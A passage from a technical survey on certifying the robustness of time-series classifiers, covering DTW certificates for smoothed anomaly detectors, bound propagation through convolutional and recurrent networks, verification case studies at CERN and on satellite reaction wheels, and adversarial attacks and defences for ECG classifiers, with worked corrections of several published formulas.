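The part of the argument about shifted noise is sound. Suppose the program draws one random offset per channel for each noisy copy, uses the inverse covariance, and computes p₁ and p₂ under zero-mean noise. Then the most common label among the noisy copies stays the same if every channel shifts by a constant of at most δ. With confidence bounds on the votes, this is a valid certificate against sensor offsets, much like the certificate against drift in the previous section.

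Algorithm 2 takes its probabilities from the noise with mean μ_P, so even a corrected formula would cover shifts around μ_P instead of around zero. This is easy to fix, because the program already collects both sets of votes. The certified offset also depends on how the noise varies over time. If the program draws new noise at each of 200 steps, a constant offset has an l2 norm √200 times its value, so the certified offset is about 14 times smaller.

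The repaired certificate has limited use because a classifier that normalises each window already gives the same label when any constant is added to the raw signal. The classifier may still be vulnerable to every other kind of change.

### Why DTW needs its own certificate

Belkhouja and colleagues proved that a DTW ball is larger than the l2 ball of the same radius, so a certified l2 radius doesn't carry over to DTW. In the earlier example, moving the spike by one step gives a series at an l2 distance of 7.07 from the original but a DTW distance of zero. A classifier with a certified l2 radius of 1 might therefore label the two series differently.

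Converting an l2 radius r into a DTW radius requires showing that every series within the DTW radius is also within l2 distance r of the input. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fortifying Time Series* for anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. They describe the result as the first certified defence under DTW.

#### The l2 radius of a smoothed detector

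The smoothed detector uses the median score over many noisy copies of the input because anomaly scores have no fixed range and a few extreme values can distort their average. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of l2 size r can raise the median to at most the original Φ(r/σ) percentile. For example, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this is the 84th percentile. If that percentile is below the alarm threshold γ, no change of l2 size up to 0.5 can cause a false alarm. The same argument also shows that an attacker can't hide an anomaly with such a change if the 16th percentile is above γ.

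The method works with any pretrained detector and estimates the percentiles by sampling. By default, it uses 1,000 noisy copies with a failure probability of 0.001.

#### The envelope

The conversion assumes constrained DTW with a limit of w steps. For each step i, let Uᵢ and Lᵢ be the highest and lowest readings of x from step i − w to step i + w. DTW must match each reading x′ᵢ of an altered series x′ to at least one reading of x in that window, so if x′ᵢ lies above Uᵢ or below Lᵢ, it adds at least the squared excess to the squared DTW distance. The square root of the sum of these squared excesses is the Keogh lower bound, which never exceeds the DTW distance.

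For x = (0, 5, 0, 0) and w = 1, the upper envelope is (5, 5, 5, 0) and the lower envelope is zero throughout. The series (0, 0, 4, 2) exceeds the upper envelope only at the last step, by 2, so the lower bound is 2. The true DTW distance, calculated with squared differences, is 3.

The DTW radius e is the smallest value of the DTW lower bound over all series outside the l2 ball of radius r. Any series with a DTW distance below e must be inside the ball, where the l2 certificate applies. This lemma holds for any lower bound on DTW.

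### The certified DTW radius

To calculate e, let the slack Δᵢ be the largest change at step i that stays within the envelope. Write M for the largest slack and R for the square root of the sum of the squared slacks. Theorem 3.3 gives e = 0 if r ≤ R, and otherwise

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

The proof looks for the series at l2 distance r that leaves the envelope by the least. It uses up the slack at every step and then puts the entire excess on the step with the most slack. But spreading the excess over all the steps, in proportion to their slack, requires less of it. The correct minimum is r − R, which follows from a short argument:

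1. Split the change at each step into a part within the envelope and a part beyond it.
2. The parts within the envelope have an l2 norm of at most R. The parts beyond it have an l2 norm equal to the Keogh bound, which is at most the DTW distance.
3. By the triangle inequality, the whole change has an l2 norm of at most R plus the DTW distance.
4. If the DTW distance is less than r − R, the l2 norm is therefore less than r, and the decision stays the same.

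Suppose a detector's score is the sum of 50 readings divided by √50, and a recording rises by 0.1 at each step. If the threshold is 1.06 above the recording's score, r is 1.06. With w = 1, the slack is 0.1 at every step, so R = 0.71. The printed formula then certifies a DTW radius of 0.70, twice the 0.35 that the corrected formula certifies.

Raising every reading by 0.15 increases the score by slightly more than 1.06 and triggers the alarm. But the raised series is only 0.41 from the original under DTW, because most of its readings are within 0.05 of the original reading one step later. The printed certificate is therefore wrong for this detector.

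When r is only slightly larger than R, the printed radius is too large by a factor of about R/M. With equal slack at 50 steps, this factor is 7. The appendix gives another formula for general norms, which subtracts only the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the envelope. In this example that radius is zero, because the last reading is already on the upper envelope, so the formula gives a DTW radius of 1.06, the same as the l2 radius.

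#### When the radius is zero

A positive radius requires r to exceed R, so the noise must be strong enough to cover every movement within the envelope. For example, if a flat baseline has a spike of height 5 and w = 1, the slack is 5 at the spike and at both neighbouring steps, so R = 5√3, or 8.66. With 1,000 noisy copies, r is at most 2.46σ, so σ must be above 3.5, and few detectors could still find the spike in that much noise.

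The same problem occurs with smoother signals. If a normalised window of 50 steps contains one full sine wave, R is about 4 at the default w = 4. The largest possible r at the default σ = 0.5 is 1.23, so the certified radius is zero. This holds even if the detector ignores timing, because the method relies only on the detector's tolerance of noise.

### Results on anomaly detectors

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight data sets. These include spacecraft telemetry (SMAP and MSL), server measurements (SMD), water data, credit card data and two single-channel series from a UCR collection. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. They used a generous version that counts a whole anomalous stretch as found once the detector flags any step in it.

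The table shows some of the results at σ = 0.5. The average radii come from the printed formula, so they are too large. This error does not affect the last column, because both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R.

| Data set and channels | Detector | F1, original → smoothed | Average DTW radius | Inputs with a radius above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP, 25 | COUTA | 0.794 → 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
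| SMD, 25 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 → 0.733 | 0.255 | 94% |
| Solar data (SWAN), 38 | TimesNet | 0.770 → 0.773 | 0.013 | 11% |
| Water, 9 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 → 0.513 | 0.189 | 99% |
| Credit card, 29 | COUTA | 0.192 → 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |
| UCR-1, 1 | COUTA | 0.672 → 0.949 | 0.177 | 69% |

On the credit card data, almost every input has a certificate, but the smoothed detector is practically useless. The study also reports a certified F1 score, which counts an anomaly only if the detector finds it and the certificate covers the attack budget. On SMAP, with σ = 1, this score was about 0.5 for attacks that try to hide anomalies by changing the input by a DTW distance of at most 0.2.

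Wider warping limits weakened the certificates, as expected from the role of R. On SMD with COUTA, raising w from 2 to 10 reduced the share of inputs with a positive radius from 83% to 71% for windows of 50 steps, and from 49% to 33% for windows of 200 steps.

Some reported radii are also larger than the stated sampling allows. The largest is 2.35, for DeepSVDDTS on MSL, but a DTW radius cannot exceed r, which is at most 1.23 in this setting. The printed formula for the confidence level may be the cause. It includes one binomial term too many, so the highest of the 1,000 sampled scores qualifies as an upper limit on almost any percentile, which would remove the cap on r.

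#### The gain under attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with the DTW attack of Belkhouja and colleagues, using a budget of 1.0. All values are F1 scores.

| Data set | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | l2-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
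| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The improvement of up to 18.7% that Liu and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2025 is a gain of 18.7 percentage points, from 0.761 to 0.948 on UCR-1. This result is empirical. The largest certified radius for COUTA on UCR-1 at the default noise level was 0.413, so no certificate covers an attack with a budget of 1.0.

The DTW certificate can't have caused the gain either, because the program calculates the radius after the detector has made its decision. The two defences must differ in how they smooth the scores. The DTW defence uses the median and a denoising step, while the l2 defence uses the original smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. Adding the envelope calculation to the l2 defence would give it a DTW radius without changing any of its decisions.

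The gains of 7 to 11 points on the other three data sets are less certain, because scores may differ by about as much between runs. The undefended COUTA scored 0.675 on SMD in the main experiment but 0.575 in this one. On MSL, the smoothed detector scored higher under attack (0.784) than it had without an attack in the main experiment (0.706).

### From two decisions to several classes

Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work, but most of their method carries over. The envelope and R depend only on the recording, and the conversion from l2 to DTW needs only a guarantee that the output stays the same within an l2 radius r. That guarantee can come from any source, such as the votes of a smoothed classifier or a Lipschitz bound. The corrected DTW radius for a classifier is therefore r − R, or zero if R is larger than r.

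Majority voting replaces the median score and the threshold γ, because a classifier with several classes has no single score to compare with a threshold. Certified accuracy then replaces the separate measures for hidden anomalies and false alarms.

The main obstacle is the size of R. For the wrist recording with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, r is at most 0.95, so the root mean square of the 1,200 slacks must be below 0.95/√1200, or 0.027 standard deviations. Even with w = 1, the readings would have to barely change from one step to the next, which is unlikely when someone is walking or running.

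## Proofs by bound propagation, for one window and for a whole recording

Bound propagation uses a network's weights and can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction. It bounds the values each layer can produce across all recordings within the budget, then checks whether another class's score could reach that of the predicted class. If it could not, the prediction is proven robust with certainty, apart from rounding errors. Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to the weights, but its certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies of the recording, not the original network's prediction, and has a small probability of being wrong.

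### Intervals through a small network

This example reuses the series (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1), with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. A small convolutional network slides the filter (2, 1) along the series, so each output is twice one reading plus the next. A ReLU then replaces negative outputs with zero. The last layer adds the first and third results and subtracts the second, which gives the correct class's lead over the only other class.

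Each filter output can move by at most (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3:

| Position | Filter output | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |

Without an attack, the lead is 0.5 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. The worst combination in the last column gives 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1, so the intervals fail to certify the label. But no series produces that combination, because the second reading would have to be both at its lowest, to bring the first output down to 0.2, and at its highest, to bring the second output up to 0.3. Intervals lose this constraint because they bound each output separately.

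### Linear relaxations and star sets

A linear relaxation keeps the readings as variables and replaces each uncertain ReLU with a straight line:

1. The first and third outputs, y₁ and y₃, are never negative within the budget, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.
2. The second output, y₂, can have either sign. Between −0.3 and 0.3, its ReLU never exceeds the line 0.5·y₂ + 0.15.
3. The lead is therefore at least (2x₁ + x₂) + (2x₃ + x₄) − 0.5·(2x₂ + x₃) − 0.15, which simplifies to 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ + x₄ − 0.15. The second reading has cancelled out.
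4. For the original series this expression equals 0.65, and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.45. The lead stays at or above 0.20, which certifies the label.

Reachable-set methods carry a whole set of possible values forward through the layers. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, use star sets. A star consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and linear constraints on their coefficients α:

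x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ d

In the example, the centre is the original series, each reading has one basis vector, and every coefficient lies between −0.1 and 0.1. To pass the star through a convolution, the program applies the filter to the centre and to each basis vector, leaving the coefficients and constraints unchanged. The second reading keeps the same coefficient in both outputs it affects, so its contributions to them can still cancel later. For an uncertain ReLU, the program adds a new coefficient and linear constraints that keep it between lines above and below the true function.

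### Complete and incomplete methods

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a label that a permitted perturbation can change. It is complete if it also settles every case, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation, linear relaxations and the star sets of Pal and colleagues are sound but incomplete. The example above shows that interval propagation can fail to certify a robust input, although Fink and colleagues list it among the complete methods.

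A complete method can split each uncertain ReLU into two cases, one where the input is negative and the output is zero, and one where the input passes through unchanged. The network is linear within each case. At a budget of 0.15, the second and third ReLUs are both uncertain, which makes four cases. The smallest lead is 0.05 in two of them and 0.125 in the other two, so the label is safe.

A linear relaxation at the same budget also needs a line below the third ReLU. The two usual choices, zero and the input, both give a lower bound of −0.10 on the lead, while a line with a slope of one quarter gives 0.01. The table shows the largest budget that each method certifies for this network and series.

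| Method | Certified up to |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.089 |
| Linear relaxation, usual lower lines | 0.133 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope, or a star set | 0.153 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.167 |

The last figure is the exact robustness margin. In complete verification, the number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU. Ten uncertain ReLUs can give 1,024 cases, and a thousand can give more than any computer could check one by one. Good verifiers rule out many cases together, but the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

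### Why recurrent networks are harder

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every time step, so a recording of 200 steps passes through 200 layers, with a new perturbation entering at each one. Suppose the hidden state is a single number:

h_t = tanh(w·h_{t−1} + u·x_t)

The slope of tanh is at most 1, so if each reading can change by up to ε, the error in the state is at most |w| times the previous error plus |u|·ε. The next table gives this bound in multiples of |u|·ε.

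| Weight w | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 1.9 billion |

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, an error bound above 2 says nothing about the state.

With several hidden numbers, intervals can widen even if the network magnifies nothing. Suppose the state consists of two numbers with equally wide intervals, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. At every step, interval propagation encloses the rotated box in an upright box 1.41 times as wide as the previous one. After eight steps, the rotations complete a full circle and return the true set of states to where it started, but the computed intervals are 16 times as wide.

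Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, reduced this loss by tracing linear bounds back to the readings:

1. Find the range of inputs that each sigmoid or tanh can receive.
2. Over that range, enclose the function between two straight lines.
3. Starting from a class score, substitute these lines step by step back in time, until linear functions of the readings bound the score from above and below.
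4. Compute the lowest score of the correct class and the highest score of each rival within the budget.
5. Raise the budget if the correct class still wins, lower it otherwise, and repeat until the largest certifiable budget is clear.

LSTMs take more work to bound because they multiply gates together. Each product depends on two uncertain quantities, so the program uses gradient descent to find planes that bound it above and below. Step 4 loses some precision because it bounds the two scores separately. Bounding their difference would let the effects of shared readings cancel, as in the small convolutional example.

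The budget applies to each time step separately and can be limited to selected steps. On images of handwritten digits cut into frames, the certified radii generally shrank as the number of frames grew and the bounds widened, a problem that faster hardware would not fix. Certifying 1,000 inputs for LSTMs on a server with 16 graphics cards took about 4 hours with 4 frames and a day with 14. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of frames, 200 steps would take two weeks on that server.

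### A bound from stable weights

The first row of the table above levels off because the weight is below 1. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, turn this into a certificate that doesn't weaken with length. They require the network to be contractive, meaning that if two different states receive the same input, the distance between them shrinks by a factor λ below 1. The argument has four steps:

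1. Suppose the input changes by at most d at every step, and one step of the network magnifies an input change by at most κ. The first state then changes by at most κd.
2. At the second step, the old change shrinks to λκd and the new input adds up to κd. Repeating this gives κd·(1 + λ + λ² + …), which never exceeds κd/(1 − λ).
3. The last layer multiplies this by at most the norm of its weights, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, multiplies it by at most its own Lipschitz constant.
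4. The label holds if the resulting change is smaller than the distance from the original probabilities to the nearest tie with another class.

With κ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the state moves by at most ten times the change per step, whether the recording has 50 steps or 5,000. But a contractive network also shrinks the effect of genuine events. After 50 further steps, at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of an early event's effect remains in the state. Such a network is a poor choice if the class depends on an event at the start of a long window.

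The third step contains an error. The paper uses a softmax constant of 1/√m for m classes, citing only a question on a mathematics forum. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant is 1/2 in every l_p norm. It cannot be lower because, when two classes are tied far ahead of the rest, raising one score by a small t and lowering the other by t changes each of their probabilities by almost t/2, however many other classes there are. With more than four classes, 1/√m is below 1/2, so the printed radius is too large. For one of the ten digit classes, Liu and colleagues report a radius of 0.0886, which falls to about 0.056 with the correct constant.

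The softmax step is also unnecessary, because the Lipschitz-margin bound applies to the scores directly. Used this way, the bound never gives a smaller l2 radius than the corrected version, and the radius has no upper limit. With softmax, the l2 distance between the probabilities and a tie can't exceed 0.71, however far ahead the winning score is.

The experiment couldn't have exposed the error. It added the same constant to every input value, which tests only one of the many directions in which the input can change, and the inputs were features from an image network, not raw pixels. The stability constraint reduced accuracy on the digits only slightly, to 94.3% from 94.6% for an unconstrained network.

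### Star sets and longer inputs

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so a program can propagate a star through it for a series of any length. Pal and colleagues use this to verify convolutional networks that accept series of different lengths. Their networks predict a number instead of a class, either the charge of a battery or the remaining life of a jet engine. A prediction counts as robust if every reachable value stays within a permitted band around the true one. For a classifier, only the last step would change, to a comparison of class scores.

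Every input in the experiments had 30 time steps. The table gives the share of 100 battery inputs that were robust and the average time per input, at noise levels of 1% and 2.5% of the mean.

| Noise affects | Robust at 1% | Robust at 2.5% | Seconds at 1% | Seconds at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, last step | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One feature, all steps | 100% | 100% | 20.9 | 21.0 |
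| All five features, last step | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All five features, all steps | 100% | 0% | 36.2 | 59.1 |

Noise at the last step alone had the same effect as noise at all 30 steps, which suggests that the prediction depends mainly on the latest readings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the bounds behave when a network uses a long history.

The engine data has 17 features, so noise on every feature at every step affects 510 readings. Pal and colleagues left this case out because it took too much computation on their laptop processor. The wrist recording has 1,200 readings, more than twice as many. Under the mildest noise at a single step, only 13% of the engine predictions were robust. However, that network predicted the remaining life poorly to begin with, so many predictions may have missed the permitted band without any noise.

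### Faults in a satellite's reaction wheels

Reaction wheels are spinning discs that turn a satellite. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) examine a classifier that checks a wheel's spin rate and friction for four kinds of fault, A to D. For faults C and D, a program estimates the jumps in friction over time and collects their sizes in a histogram. Two small networks classify these histograms as no fault or one of three levels of urgency.

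Each network has only ten ReLUs, so the verification program Marabou can settle every query completely. The obstacle is the program that produces the histograms, which no available verifier can analyse. Longuet and colleagues therefore approximate its effect:

1. Disturb a correctly classified series ten times. Random noise and missing data differ with each draw, while trends and changes of scale use a range of strengths.
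2. Compute the histogram of each disturbed series.
3. Record the lowest and highest value in every bin. All histograms between these limits form the envelope.
4. Let Marabou search the envelope for a histogram with a different label. If none exists, the series counts as robust.

For each class and strength, the study plots the share of series that passed but does not list the values. The table summarises the authors' reading of the curves.

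| Disturbance | Effect on the share that passed |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Smallest effect among the three random noises |
| Gaussian noise | Clearly larger than for uniform noise |
| Poisson noise | Largest effect among the random noises |
| Linear trend | No radical change |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% | No radical change for most classes |
| Amplitude scaling | Strong fall above 2% |

Shares were higher when only the difference between "fault" and "no fault" mattered. Scaling mostly changed the urgency level, but when it affected detection, it was more likely to hide a fault than to cause a false alarm.

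These shares leave out series that the classifier gets wrong without any disturbance, so they are not certified accuracies. On the two higher urgency levels of fault D, the classifier is right only 80% and 86% of the time. The envelope is estimated from ten random copies, which don't show what a deliberate attacker could do. It can also miss random disturbances. For a continuous quantity, an eleventh random draw falls outside the range of the first ten with probability 2/11, or 18%. The histograms seem to vary less than that suggests, since using 100 copies instead of 10 widened the envelopes by only about 2%.

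The envelope also includes histograms that no disturbance could produce, because it lets every bin vary independently. We can't conclude anything about the satellite from a counterexample among them. For fault D, the bins hold relative frequencies, which must add up to 1. Marabou accepts linear constraints, so adding this equation would remove some of the impossible histograms.

Longuet and colleagues also proved, without relying on random copies, that the network for fault C gives the same label to every histogram in certain regions. For example, every histogram inside the outer limits for urgency 1 receives that label if its weighted sum, the total of each bin's value times its position, is between 1.32 and 1.83. This region excludes 11% of the correctly classified histograms of that class. They found similar regions for urgency 3 and for "no fault C", but none for urgency 2 or for any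 class of fault D.

### Crystal alignment at CERN

The network at CERN is far larger. It has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters applied at 630 time steps, so it computes 262,080 ReLUs for each window. It then averages each filter's output over time and computes scores for "channeling", "partial well" (a weaker trapping effect at an unwanted angle) and "no channeling". CERN's experts labelled 1,689 windows for training and testing.

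Besides size, the normalisation before the network makes verification difficult, because it divides by a standard deviation that the attacker can also change. The convolutions and averaging are easier because they are linear, and verifiers have standard relaxations for ReLU. Suppose a reading lies one standard deviation above the window's mean, and every reading can change by up to 0.12 standard deviations. If the mean and standard deviation were fixed, the normalised reading would stay between 0.88 and 1.12. Since they aren't, interval arithmetic must also allow the mean to shift by 0.12 and the standard deviation to vary between 0.88 and 1.12 times its original value. The range becomes 0.76/1.12 = 0.68 to 1.24/0.88 = 1.41, about three times as wide, before the first convolution. These extremes can't occur together, because the mean shifts by the full 0.12 only if every reading moves by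 the same amount in the same direction, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A tighter proof needs a relaxation designed for normalisation.

Fink and colleagues therefore produced no certificates and estimated robustness with the raw-signal attacks described earlier. To run these attacks with standard software, they added a first layer to the attacked model. The attacker chooses numbers between −1 and 1, and the layer scales them into a permitted perturbation. The usual preprocessing follows, which also pads each window with zeros to 630 steps. Based on noise in real beam-loss data, they limited the part of the perturbation common to both detectors to 0.10 standard deviations and the part specific to each detector to 0.02.

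Leaving out parts of the preprocessing distorted the measured accuracy in both directions. With one software library, the full attack left 83.8% of windows correct. An attack that held the mean and standard deviation fixed appeared to lower accuracy to 77.7%, but many of its adversarial examples failed on the deployed program, where accuracy was 86.8%. For an attack that could alter the padding, the apparent accuracy was 71.6% and the accuracy on the deployed program was 91.9%. Both simplified attacks searched impossible inputs and missed real weaknesses that the full attack found.

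Fine-tuning the network on attacked windows made it more robust, as these results with the other library show:

| Common and individual budgets | Original network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The gain without an attack is one test window out of 296. The gains under attack are much larger, but training and testing both used PGD, so a different attack might reduce them.

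### One reading in many windows

Operators at CERN look for a peak in the "channeling" score as the crystal turns, so a single wrong label matters less than a run of them. Each new reading shifts the window by one time step. A changed reading therefore appears in as many consecutive windows as each window has steps, and it must have the same value in all of them.

Separate proofs do not enforce this condition. For 16 consecutive windows of 630 steps, they let an attacker choose perturbations for 16 × 630 = 10,080 time steps, although the stretch of recording contains only 645. If the budget is a fraction of each window's standard deviation, the perturbation of a shared reading must also stay within the smallest limit among the windows that contain it.

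Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive misclassified windows in which overlapping windows have the same values for the readings they share. They call the sequence smooth if the class probabilities change only slightly from one window to the next. Smoothness matters because an operator would notice a jump. They optimised one perturbation over windows 190 to 205 of a real scan. It lowered the "channeling" score throughout the targeted region and changed the label to "partial well", while the rest of the scan looked the same. An operator could miss the correct angle and have to repeat the scan. This one example shows that such attacks exist, but not how common they are.

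An adversarial sequence is maximal if no permitted value of the next reading keeps it going. Fink and colleagues prove that checking this is itself a local robustness problem:

1. The next window contains the altered readings of the current one, except the oldest, plus one new time step.
2. The altered readings are already fixed, so the attacker can choose only the perturbation of the new step.
3. The sequence can continue exactly when some permitted choice makes the classifier mislabel the next window.
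4. Showing that it can't continue therefore means proving that every permitted choice gives the correct label.

A failed attack is not enough for step 4, but this problem is much smaller than ordinary verification because the crystal has two detectors and only two readings are free. With a Lipschitz bound on the scores, checking a fine grid of values for these two readings could settle whether any attack can succeed. Such a bound can also show that a mistake will persist, if the wrong class leads by more than the scores can change when the window moves on.

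### Rules over a sequence of scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express properties over time, such as a run of correct or incorrect labels. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen propose verifying such properties for sliding-window classifiers under attack, in a workshop paper that RWTH Aachen announced in *Paper at RExAI 2026*. The STL rule then applies to the sequence of classifier scores, not to the recording itself. For example, "the detection score stays at or above θ for h steps" becomes always[0, h−1] (score ≥ θ), and its STL robustness is the lowest of the h scores minus θ. A proof must show that this robustness stays positive for every permitted perturbation of the recording.

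The simplest proof computes a lower bound on each window's score separately, then evaluates the rule on those bounds. If the bounds are exact and the rule uses only "always" and "and", the result is also exact. This is because the perturbation that minimizes the weakest window's score is also a permitted perturbation of the whole recording, and one low score is enough to break the rule.

Rules with "eventually" or "or" are different, because an attacker must break several windows at once. Suppose a recording has the seven readings 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and a detector scores each window of three readings by its last reading minus its first. All five windows score 0.60. The rule requires a score of at least 0.45 in two consecutive windows somewhere in the recording:

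eventually[0,3] always[0,1] (score ≥ 0.45)

With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, each score can fall or rise by 0.2.

| Window | Readings | Separate bounds | Attack on window 2 only | Attack on windows 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
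| 5 | 5 to 7 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Every separate lower bound is below 0.45, so the separate proofs give the rule a robustness of 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 and fail. A joint proof succeeds:

1. To break the rule, an attacker must push at least one window of every consecutive pair below 0.45. Windows 2 and 4 would be enough. Every other way of doing it also includes two windows that are two positions apart, such as 1 and 3.
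2. Two such windows share one reading, which is the last in the earlier window and the first in the later one. Lowering it reduces the first score but raises the second by the same amount.
3. The sum of the two scores therefore doesn't depend on the shared reading. It starts at 1.20 and can fall only to 1.00.
4. At least one of the two scores is then 0.50 or higher, so the attacker can't push both below 0.45. The rule holds with a robustness of at least 0.05, and the attack in the last column attains exactly this value.

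The table also shows that proving one particular attack can't go further doesn't rule out a more damaging one. After lowering window 2 as far as possible, the attacker can't bring window 4 below 0.60, but a different choice for the shared reading brings both windows down to 0.50. If the threshold were 0.55, the first attack would break only window 2, while the second would break both.

Linear relaxations can supply such joint proofs for real networks. They bound each window's score by a linear function of the readings, so the program that combines the windows can account for the readings they share. Interval bounds lose this information. A joint proof for 16 windows at CERN could involve 16 copies of the network, or about 4.2 million ReLUs. Overlapping windows could share most of their convolution outputs if the network read the raw signal. But each window is normalised by its own mean and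 standard deviation, so the same raw reading has a different value in each copy.

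## What has been shown for medical and other sensor signals

Neural networks now classify heart and brain recordings from hospital monitors, watches and headsets. An attacker can alter a recording by editing the stored data or by directing interference at the sensor, and ordinary faults such as a loose electrode can also alter it. Most attacks researchers have tested edit the stored data, which gives the attacker the most control.

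### Smooth attacks on heart recordings

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack that most later ECG studies use. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2020. The researchers used 8,528 single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, each 9 to 60 seconds long, and kept a tenth for testing. Their convolutional network classified recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise, with 88% accuracy.

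An ordinary PGD attack on an ECG adds visible square-wave jumps that no heart produces. Each step moves every reading up or down by the same amount, so with a budget of 10, many readings end up exactly 10 above or below their original values. The perturbation then jumps between these two levels.

Han and colleagues removed the jumps by replacing each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, called a Gaussian kernel. With the narrowest kernel, which covers five readings, a jump from −10 to +10 becomes −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10. The attack averages the results of five kernels, the widest covering 19 readings. Smoothing a finished attack would weaken it, so the program optimises the smoothed version directly:

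1. Run PGD for 20 steps to get a starting perturbation.
2. Smooth the perturbation, add it to the recording and compute the loss.
3. Follow the gradient back through the smoothing and adjust the unsmoothed perturbation, keeping every value within the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 40 rounds.

The weights of each kernel add up to one, so smoothing keeps the perturbation within the budget. Smooth attacks therefore stay inside the ordinary l-infinity ball, and any certificate for that ball covers them.

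The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack counted as successful only if the network labeled them "normal", which is the more dangerous mistake. For the other classes, any wrong label counted.

Two clinicians then compared 250 attacked recordings with their originals and on average placed 246.5 of the pairs in the same class, so the attack rarely changed the true diagnosis. They also tried to pick out the attacked recording in 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 100 made with the smooth attack. They succeeded 95% of the time with PGD and 62% of the time with the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. The clinician who specialises in the heart's electrical activity scored 65% on the smooth attack, about three standard deviations above guessing. The paper's claim that experts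 cannot distinguish the smooth attacks is therefore slightly too strong.

The altered recordings have other misclassified signals close to them. Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered recording, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version. A majority vote over copies with noise this weak would therefore also return the wrong label for that recording.

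Han and colleagues give no unit for their budget of 10, but it is probably microvolts, because *SCAR* (2025) gives 10 microvolts as an example of the usual limit in ECG attacks. *SCAR* also argues that such attacks matter little in practice, because a cardiologist would see the high-frequency noise as jitter and filter it out. The clinicians' 95% success rate against PGD supports this argument, but their 62% against the smooth attack does not. The argument also doesn't apply when a watch classifies recordings that no cardiologist reads.

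### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

An attack designed for an undefended network may fail on a defended one only because the two networks have different weaknesses. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, using the same recordings and network design as Han and colleagues.

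Their defence adds adversarial training to defensive distillation, so both of its networks train on an equal mix of original recordings and recordings altered by the smooth attack. The table gives accuracy under this attack, averaged over five training runs. The attacks in the middle column were computed on an undefended network, and those in the last column on the defended network itself.

| Defence | Attack made on an undefended network | Attack made on the defended network |
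|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian penalty | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Distillation alone | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The Jacobian penalty gives no protection when the attacker uses the defended network, although every defence appears to help in the middle column. The penalty strength came from Ma and Liang's experiments on other recordings and may not suit these. Adversarial distillation beats adversarial training by 2.3 percentage points in the last column, several times the variation between training runs.

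Three details of the experiments weaken the results:

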